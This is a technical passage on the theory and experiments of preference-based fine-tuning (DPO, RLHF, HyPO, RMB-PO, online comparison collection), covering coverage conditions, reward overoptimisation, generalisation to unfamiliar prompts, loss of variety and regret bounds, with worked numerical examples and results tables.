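VRPO generates extra pairs of responses only to steady its fit to the human comparisons. Other methods train the policy directly on text that people never judged. A developer can use three kinds of training data:

| Training data | Who or what scores it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs | people | DPO |
| New responses to judged prompts | the reward model | RLHF on the original prompts |
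| Responses to new prompts | the reward model | InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage |

The new responses and prompts require no further human work, and any benefit comes from applying the reward model's existing scores in more places.

### Coverage conditions for DPO and RLHF

Song and colleagues compare DPO and RLHF under two coverage conditions. *Global coverage* requires a constant C such that no possible policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Because one possible policy always gives the rarest response, C is at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. For hundred-token responses, C is at least 10^450. *Local coverage* requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

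A counterexample with three responses shows why DPO needs global coverage. The reference policy produces the first two responses but never the third. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are each 0.01 too low, which is a mean squared error of 0.0001. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives each of these two responses exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of the probability it has under the best policy. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and so is the loss on the penalised objective.

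More comparisons of the first two responses would not help. Both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount, so their difference is correct and the DPO loss is already at its minimum.

The infinite loss overstates the practical danger, because a language model normally gives every response some probability. If the reference probability of the third response were 10^−20, that response would add only about 0.42 to the penalty, but users would still receive it 9.5% of the time, however bad it was.

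RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third response an arbitrarily high score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming that learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. The assumption is reasonable because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no comparable limit, because a log ratio of probabilities can be arbitrarily large.

The assumption also limits how far the RLHF policy can move from the reference policy. The RLHF policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on its training objective, and it can gain at most 2R′ in learned reward, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β.

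Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned or implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. Leaving out fixed factors, the bounds on regret, measured on the penalised objective, are

DPO: C_global × √ε

RLHF: C_local × √ε, where C_local covers policies with a KL divergence of up to 2R′/β.

C_local is never larger than C_global, and Song and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF often outperforms DPO. But they note that C_local can grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is small. With a KL divergence of 1, a policy can give a response a probability of 1% even if the reference policy made it e^100 times less likely. If the rarest response has a reference probability of 10^−450, C_local at that divergence is at least about 10^447, which is not much smaller than C_global. Separating the two methods therefore requires the additional assumption that C_local is reasonably small.

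The exp(r/β) rule gives a more useful limit when training finds the exact optimum. If true and learned rewards both lie between −1 and 1, neither the best policy nor the RLHF policy can make a response more than exp(2/β) times as likely as it was before training. This factor is about 7.4 at β = 1 but about 485 million at β = 0.1, where the bound is almost uninformative unless the reward model is nearly perfect.

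The coverage constant multiplies the approximation error included in the error ε, as in Amortila and colleagues' bound. The two methods can also have different values of ε, so a smaller coverage constant does not guarantee that RLHF does better.

### HyPO: new responses without new scores

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the judged pairs and adds a KL penalty on new responses. At each update, the current policy generates responses to prompts from the dataset, and training penalises responses that the current policy gives a much higher probability than the reference policy does. Computing the penalty takes only the two policies' probabilities, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic.

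In the three-answer example, suppose people have compared only the short and medium answers, β is 4.5, and the policy can set all three probabilities separately. DPO then determines only the ratio of medium to short, so the long answer could have any share. Adding a very small online penalty selects the policy with that ratio that is closest to the reference policy, which gives the short, medium and long answers 17%, 47% and 36%. If the long answer is worthless, this policy's expected reward is 2.75, up from 2.17 before training.

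A linear policy with the same ratio must give the long answer 67%, and it earns a reward of 1.44. A very small penalty cannot change this, and a larger one would also weaken the correct preference for medium over short. HyPO therefore helps where the comparisons do not determine the policy, but much less where the policy class ties an unseen response to the judged ones. The penalty also lowers the reward when the long answer is good. If that answer is worth 10, the separate-entry policy earns 6.34 and the linear policy 8.09.

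On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, HyPO improved on DPO at both model sizes. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did when Song and colleagues trained for five passes over the data instead of one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

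HyPO's win rate on TL;DR remains below PPO's. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. PPO can also make a new response more likely if the reward model scores it highly, whereas HyPO uses new responses only to penalise the policy for drifting from the reference model.

### Adding prompts without comparisons

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, separate the effect of new responses from that of new prompts. Their first method, RMB-PO, optimises the policy against a reward model, using the policy's own responses to the judged prompts. RMB-PO+ does the same on a larger set of prompts without comparisons.

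They bound regret, without a KL penalty, by

2ε_r + 2ε_s for RMB-PO, and 2ε_r + 2ε_s + 2ε_a for methods that train only on judged responses.

ε_r is the reward model's largest error on any prompt and response, ε_s is the error from using a sample of prompts, and ε_a is the error from using a sample of responses. New responses remove ε_a and new prompts are meant to reduce ε_s, but neither changes ε_r. Li and colleagues expect ε_r to vanish with unlimited comparisons, but this requires the reward class to contain the true reward.

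The definition of ε_s is too broad to show the benefit of more prompts. It takes the worst case over every possible reward function, including one that is 0 on the sampled prompts and 1 on all others. When prompts almost never repeat, ε_s is close to 1 however many prompts the developer adds. A useful bound would have to be limited to the functions that the networks can represent.

The experiments are more informative. In the linear problem, a prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are four responses, numbered a = 0 to 3. The true reward is

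(a + 1) × cos(πs) + 2 × sin(πs)/(a + 1).

Response 3 is best when s is below about 0.35, and response 0 is best above that. The best policy gets an average reward of 1.86, compared with 0.66 for choosing at random. The learner has 20 comparisons, and RMB-PO+ also has 200 more prompts. In one version the policy uses the same features as the reward, and in the other its features swap the sine and the cosine.

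In the neural problem, each prompt is a list of 50 numbers, there are ten responses, and both the reward model and the policy are small networks. The learner has 50 comparisons and up to 500 extra prompts. The table gives the average regret.

| Problem | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
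| Neural | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

New prompts helped slightly even when the policy had the right features. Li and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the average over all prompts, but that explanation does not fit this version of the problem. One policy in the class, whose weights are the reward model's weights divided by β, maximises the penalised learned reward on every prompt. Exact training would therefore return this policy from either 20 prompts or 200, and DPO would return it too.

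The differences in the first row must come from optimisation error. With β = 0.01, the policy's weights have to grow to 100 times the reward model's, and gradient ascent may not have got that far. Extra prompts probably gave gradient ascent a better direction early on.

With different features, the policy class does not contain the best policy. As s rises, the best policy switches directly from response 3 to response 0, but a policy with these features has to pass through responses 2 and 1. If it always gives its highest-scoring response, its regret is at least 0.08. New prompts cannot remove this approximation error, but they help training find the best policy in the class for the prompts that users send. In the earlier example with s1 and s2, thousands of new prompts would nearly eliminate the risk of an unlucky sample, provided the reward model was right on both.

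New prompts helped most on the neural problem, where regret fell from 0.323 to 0.197 with 100 extra prompts, and only to 0.186 with 500. Fifty prompts cover little of a 50-dimensional space, so a flexible policy trained only on them can behave almost arbitrarily on other prompts.

### When new prompts spread a mistake

In the linear problem, the reward class contained the true reward. In the neural problem, the reward model had one more layer than the network that generated the true rewards. Neither experiment therefore tests a seriously misspecified reward model, a case in which new prompts can do harm.

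In the earlier example with s1 and s2, suppose the policy has a separate entry for each prompt, starting at 50:50. Suppose also that people have judged only responses to s1, and the reward model's features make it score A higher on s2 as well. If the developers train only on s1, the policy learns A there and stays at 50:50 on s2, so its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If they add s2 as an unjudged prompt, the policy learns A there too, and its reward is 0.70. With a correct reward model, adding s2 would have raised the reward to 1.0.

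New prompts therefore help when the reward model is more reliable on them than the policy's untrained behaviour. With only one shared parameter, the policy would have answered A on s2 even without the extra prompts. When a policy can treat prompts more separately, its behaviour on new prompts depends more on whether developers train on them and on how the reward model scores the responses. *RewardBench 2* reports worse results when reward models and PPO used different prompts, which suggests that this matters in practice.

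Repeated training on new responses can also magnify an error. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, examine methods that keep one reward model for several rounds but measure each round's KL penalty from the previous round's policy. If training solves each round exactly, K rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/K. For the overrated response that began with a probability of 1%, one round at β = 1 raises the probability to 2.7%, but ten such rounds raise it to 99.6%. Measuring the penalty from the original reference policy in every round prevents this build-up.

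### Collecting new comparisons from the current policy

New human comparisons of the latest policy's responses can correct a reward model's mistakes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most RLHF implementations as offline, meaning developers have people compare responses from fixed policies once. But *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes repeated collection as widespread in industry.

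Collecting new human comparisons as training proceeds can improve coverage. If the reference policy gives a good response 1% of the time, about 2% of sampled pairs compare it with something else. If one round of training raises its probability to 30%, that share rises to 42% in the next batch. Responses that the reward model overrates also become more common, so people get a chance to reject them.

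Kim and colleagues analyse this process for DPO with linear features. Let C be their measure of how poorly the starting policy covers the best one, R the largest size allowed for the policy's weights, and ε the acceptable distance from the best policy's weights. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of comparisons needed is

offline: at least C/ε² in the worst case

on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε).

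With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these come to one million and 46,000. The offline figure applies to starting policies built to be especially uninformative, so the advantage may be smaller in typical cases. Both methods also need on the order of C comparisons before they learn much, because the first batch always comes from the starting policy. If a good response almost never appears in that batch, people rarely get the chance to prefer it.

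Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on C by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to vary the features in every direction. In theory, two rounds are then enough. However, their procedure requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt, and they leave open how to avoid this.

Wolf and colleagues tested collecting preferences repeatedly, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO against reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but the improvement shrank after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up they tried.

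Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was robust, though it limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

The remaining overoptimisation could come from approximation error, since the gold model was at least 40 times as large as the reward models. Estimation error is at least as likely a cause, because the four rounds provided only about 4,000 comparisons in total, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

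Choosing comparisons more carefully may save many more labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and policy as each batch of choices arrives, and use the reward model's uncertainty to select informative comparisons. With Google's Gemma models, this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect one million labels to match one billion. A large ratio of labels need not mean a large difference in quality, because if offline performance has almost levelled off, a slightly better method can match it with a tiny fraction of the data.

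### What new comparisons cannot repair

The guarantees for online collection assume that the model class is large enough. Kim and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the best policy, and say that their bounds would otherwise include an extra error term. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) needs no coverage assumption, because its algorithm explores. The algorithm's total regret over T episodes grows as √T, so its average regret per episode approaches zero. But the paper assumes that the function class contains the best policy's value function and is *complete*, meaning that computing a value one step earlier from any function in the class gives another function in the class. A larger class is more likely to contain the right function, but it may not be complete, because the function computed from each added function must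 also be in the class.

In the three-answer example with true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 0, the class is too small, and the linear policy gives the worthless long answer 67% of the time. If people make unlimited comparisons of that policy's own responses, the developers can refit the reward model to these comparisons and retrain from the reference policy at β = 4.5. The new policy gives the long answer 25% of the time, and expected reward rises from 1.44 to 2.21.

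Further rounds bring no lasting improvement. The reward stays near 2.2, well below the 3.53 possible with separate entries, because a linear reward model still cannot rank the medium answer first.

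## How trained models do on new kinds of prompt

The approximation error in the three-answer example is easy to calculate because the true reward is known. For a trained language model, researchers instead compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Performance can drop on unfamiliar prompts because the model class is too small, because there is too little data, or because of *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of input between training and use.

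A control experiment could separate the effects of distribution shift, estimation error and approximation error. Researchers would train a second copy of the model on the same amount of data, drawn from the new kind of prompt. Any improvement over the original on those prompts would measure the effect of the shift. They would then add data until performance stopped rising, which would remove the estimation error. The remaining shortfall would be approximation error, apart from disagreement among judges and any optimisation error.

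### Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF, using LLaMA 7B. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and the other two methods start from the resulting model. The RLHF runs used PPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

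The summarisation experiments used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. The instruction-following experiments used models released by the AlpacaFarm project. One unfamiliar test set, AlpacaEval, contains instructions from several public datasets. The other, Sequential Instructions, contains prompts that each ask for several connected steps. GPT-4 judged each response against a reference answer.

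| Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Order on both, best first | Drop on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | News articles | best-of-16, RLHF, supervised | similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | much smaller for RLHF |

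RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning everywhere, but its advantage clearly grew only on the hardest shift. On AlpacaEval, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against the supervised model were slightly higher than on familiar prompts, by about 3.5 points.

Extra prompts could explain the advantage of RMB-PO+, but they cannot explain RLHF's advantage in the summarisation task, where the supervised and RLHF stages used the same posts. RLHF also used 64,000 comparisons that the supervised model was not trained on. Best-of-16 used those comparisons without changing the policy and did even better, so the information in the reward model is enough to explain the advantage on summaries. On Sequential Instructions, answer length is another possible explanation. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which may suit prompts with several steps or simply get better ratings from GPT-4. Comparing answers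 of equal length would test this explanation.

The reward model's accuracy fell from 75.8% on Reddit comparisons to 71.6% on news comparisons. Much of this drop may reflect noisier labels, since annotators agreed about 70% of the time on Reddit summaries and 66% on news summaries. If two judges agree with probability a, no predictor can match an individual judge more often than (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. This ceiling is 82% for Reddit and 78% for news, a fall of 3.3 points before rounding, compared with the 4.2-point fall in accuracy. Kirk and colleagues' view that the reward model may have lost almost nothing is therefore plausible. Its accuracy is up to 6 or 7 points below the ceiling on both kinds of text, and that shortfall could include approximation error that the change from Reddit to news does not reveal.

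The evidence that RLHF policies do better on news articles is weaker. To check GPT-4's judgements, Kirk and colleagues had two people judge each model's responses to 25 prompts from every test set. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's summary to the reference.

| Judge | Reddit, RLHF | Reddit, supervised | News, RLHF | News, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
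| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model in six cases and the other model in two, while people rated the two models equally. Eight articles are too few to support a conclusion.

### Varying the size of the model

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation study with OPT models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on shorter posts and tested on longer ones, and also split the posts by sentiment and by forum. As the models grew, the drop in performance on unfamiliar posts shrank more clearly for RLHF than for supervised fine-tuning.

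As with Gao and colleagues' proxies, this trend could reflect less approximation error or better pretrained features. The scores came from a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT reward model trained on all the comparisons, and this reward model may share errors with the models it scored.

A small test changed the model class more directly by freezing layers. Training all the layers, rather than freezing 80% of them, raised accuracy only from 48.2% to 49.6% for a reward model with 125 million parameters, from 49.8% to 50.8% for one with 350 million, and from 53.8% to 55.9% for one with 1.3 billion.

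The two smallest models were no better than guessing, even after training on at least 45,000 comparisons. Approximation error is an unlikely explanation, because Gao and colleagues' much smaller proxies learned from noise-free labels once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons. Noisy labels or poor optimisation seem more likely. Repeating the test with noise-free labels from a larger reward model would help distinguish these two explanations.

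### Loss of variety

RLHF also made the summaries of a given post much more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored how much their wording and meaning varied. They also compared summaries across posts, using one summary per post. Higher scores mean more variety.

| OPT model and measure | Same post: supervised | Same post: RLHF | Different posts: supervised | Different posts: RLHF |
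|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, wording | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 125 million, meaning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 6.7 billion, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When given the same post repeatedly, the largest RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the supervised model's. In the LLaMA experiments, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues take this reduction as evidence of *mode collapse*, a tendency to produce similar text whatever the prompt.

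A model can lose variety in its responses to a single prompt even without approximation error. Under the exp(r/β) rule with β = 0.05, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 55. An unrestricted policy with a perfect reward model would therefore also concentrate on a few responses.

Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher penalties reduced variety and generally lowered quality too. A higher penalty should instead restore variety, because it keeps the policy closer to the supervised model. The policy class contains the supervised model, because training starts from it, so this result points to optimisation error. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), changing the training method was enough to recover some of the variety on the same Reddit task, with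 average increases over PPO of 18% for Llama-3.2-1B and 14% for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Changing the data or the training method

Later experiments suggest that models trained with supervised fine-tuning often do poorly on new prompts because of their training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the problem to instructions that always take the same form. When the training data included varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised models matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. The improvement did not require a larger network, which helps separate the effect of data from that of network size.

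*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, for problems with K possible solution methods, the supervised model's error on a shifted test is of order 1/K³ if the test needs only methods that each make up at least 1/log K of the training answers for that kind of problem. With K = 1,000, the threshold is 14%, so at most six methods can meet it. The theorem therefore covers changes in how often problems need these common methods, but not problems that need a rare one.

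*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning generalised best when researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task about its own behaviour and tested it on a wider set of such tasks. Supervised fine-tuning left the model worse on the wider set than before training, in all six data formats they tried.

The researchers attribute this collapse to the narrow form of the training answers, which left the model unable to produce the varied formats that the other tasks required. The fine-tuning trained a small adapter added to the network, and setting that adapter to zero restores the original model. The policy class therefore still contained a better policy, so approximation error cannot explain the decline. On another task, more varied supervised data raised Qwen3-8B's score from −0.377 to −0.024, still below a trivial baseline, while reinforcement learning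 produced a positive score. These tasks don't use human preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training an ordinary (explicit) reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model on the same comparisons. The two fitted the training data about equally well, but across five settings where the test data was distributed differently from the training data, the DPO policy's implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 points in the worst case.

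*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but about as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. These results fit the paper's explanation that implicit rewards are sensitive to exact tokens. A general inability to handle unfamiliar text would have made them worse on the new subjects too.

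A small example shows how the dependence on tokens arises. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No" in reply to some prompt, and training changes only the last layer. An explicit reward model processes the response before scoring it, so if "Yes" and "Sure" have similar features, and so do "No" and "Nope", the model also learns to score "Sure" above "Nope".

The policy computes each token's log probability from the features of the prompt and a separate vector for that token. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which involves only those two tokens' vectors. Training on comparisons of "Yes" with "No" therefore leaves the vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged, and their implicit rewards stay exactly equal no matter how many comparisons people make.

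A few comparisons of "Sure" with "Nope" would fix this, so the failure is a coverage problem. Training the whole network can also spread the preference to similar tokens, as in the experiments on likelihood displacement. The corresponding control for a real model is to add reworded responses to the training data. If a gap remained even with unlimited rewordings, that would suggest the cause was the model class, which the experiments in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* deliberately restricted by freezing layers.

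### A bound based on the number of prompts

Li and colleagues bound the regret on new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is linear and that training receives its exact value for every response, so the analysis leaves out human comparisons and reward-model error. The theorem also assumes *feature coverage*, meaning that the features of every possible prompt and response lie close to the directions that the training prompts cover. That distance must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

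These assumptions explain why the regret disappears. Let θ be the policy's weights and θ* the weights of the true reward. The gradient of the training objective is V(θ* − θ), where the matrix V measures how much the features vary among the policy's responses. When this gradient is zero, θ agrees with θ* in every direction that the training prompts cover, and feature coverage extends this agreement to new prompts. If the true reward is not linear, no θ* exists.

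Part of the analysis also requires a prompt's possible responses to have linearly independent features. The three-answer example breaks this condition because it has three responses but only two features. With LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features, a prompt could meet the condition only if it had at most 4,096 possible responses.

Developers cannot calculate the bound's constant, which depends on the size of the true weights and on the worst case over all possible training sets. Even the smallest constant the formula allows gives a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the bound on regret for InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts is about 6.7 at 95% confidence. The untrained reference policy has a regret of at most 2, and the bound falls below 2 only with about 560,000 prompts.

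In theory, gradient ascent needs n² steps to reach the same 1/√n rate as exact training, or n⁴ if each step uses a single random prompt. For 31,000 prompts, that is about a billion steps or a billion billion steps, respectively. Li and colleagues' simulations with 24 and 32 features agree with the 1/√n rate, but they were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring misspecification could lead developers to underestimate errors.

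### A bound with separate terms for reward shift and clipping

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the difference between a policy's measured score and its true value on the penalised objective. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but not that they are linear. The measured score uses the learned reward, n prompts and K responses to each prompt. The score also limits the log ratio in the KL penalty to between −τ and τ, so that rare extreme values do not dominate. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ and is the sum of three terms.

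| Error | Bound | Can developers measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))] | yes |
| Reward shift | C × √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution) | not from preference labels alone |
| KL clipping | β × average amount removed by clipping | approximately, from sampled responses |

With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.14. Using 4,000 prompts with one response each would reduce it to 0.09. More data does not reduce the clipping term, but developers can reduce it by raising τ, so it isn't approximation error.

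The reward-shift term combines the reward model's approximation error with its estimation error, so developers could not tell from a large value whether to collect more comparisons or use a larger network. Tang and colleagues note that the squared error in this term typically cannot be measured from preference labels. One reason is that comparisons determine only differences in reward.

The factor C measures how far the prompts and responses in use differ from those used to train the reward model. In the example where one response in a hundred is bad, we can halve both β and the rewards so that the rewards fit between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the policy, which still produces the bad response 99.6% of the time. The reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 and C is about 10, so the bound on the reward-shift error is 1.0. This is almost exactly the true error, because all of the reward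 model's error is on the bad response.

For new kinds of prompt, C can be far too pessimistic, because it depends only on probabilities, not on the features that prompts share. If a kind of prompt makes up 10% of use but only 0.1% of the labelled prompts, the change in prompts alone makes C about 3.3. If the labelled data could never include that kind, C is infinite and the theorem does not apply. News articles are essentially such a kind for a reward model trained only on Reddit posts, yet Kirk and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy of only 4.2 points. Li and colleagues' condition would count a news article as covered if its features resembled combinations of those in the training data, though their theorem does not allow for a change in the distribution of prompts.

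The bound also omits the policy's approximation error, because it compares a policy's measured score with its own true value. With the correct reward model and unlimited test prompts, the one-parameter policy from the example with s1 and s2 would have a measured reward of 0.7, equal to its true reward. The error as Tang and colleagues define it would be zero, even though the policy's regret is 0.3.

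### A bound computed from the learned weights

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to make a bound computable by replacing the unknown true weights with the learned ones. For a linear reward with d weights and n comparisons, the bound on regret works out as

2b² × √(8d log(2d/δ)/n) / (ζα).

Here b is the maximum length of a feature vector. The factor ζ is at most ¼ and is smaller when choices can be very predictable. The quantity α measures how well the comparisons cover the direction they cover least. If some change to the weights would leave every fitted difference in reward the same, α is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

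Developers can calculate α for a small model, but it's normally zero for a large network, whose parameters far outnumber the comparisons. α can be positive for just the 4,096 final weights of LLaMA 7B with 100,000 comparisons. But even in the best case the bound is about 16,000, while a reward difference of 3 is enough for the higher-reward response to be chosen 95% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward lies inside the model class. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a meaningful bound exists when it does not.

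Their experiment comes closer to isolating approximation error, though it uses a simulated running robot instead of a language model. They trained a reward model with 84 parameters on 100 comparisons labelled using the simulator's reward. They then added 50 comparisons, chosen at random or to increase α.

| Comparisons | Accuracy | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 73.4% | 0.57 |
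| 50 more, chosen at random | 77.4% | 0.68 |
| 50 more, chosen to increase α | 96.4% | 0.99 |

All three cases used the same architecture, so its limits can account for at most 3.6 of the 26.6 percentage points by which the first model fell short of perfect accuracy. The rest came from too few or poorly chosen comparisons, or from how training used them. A similar experiment with a language model could use a gold reward model to label responses to the new kind of prompt.
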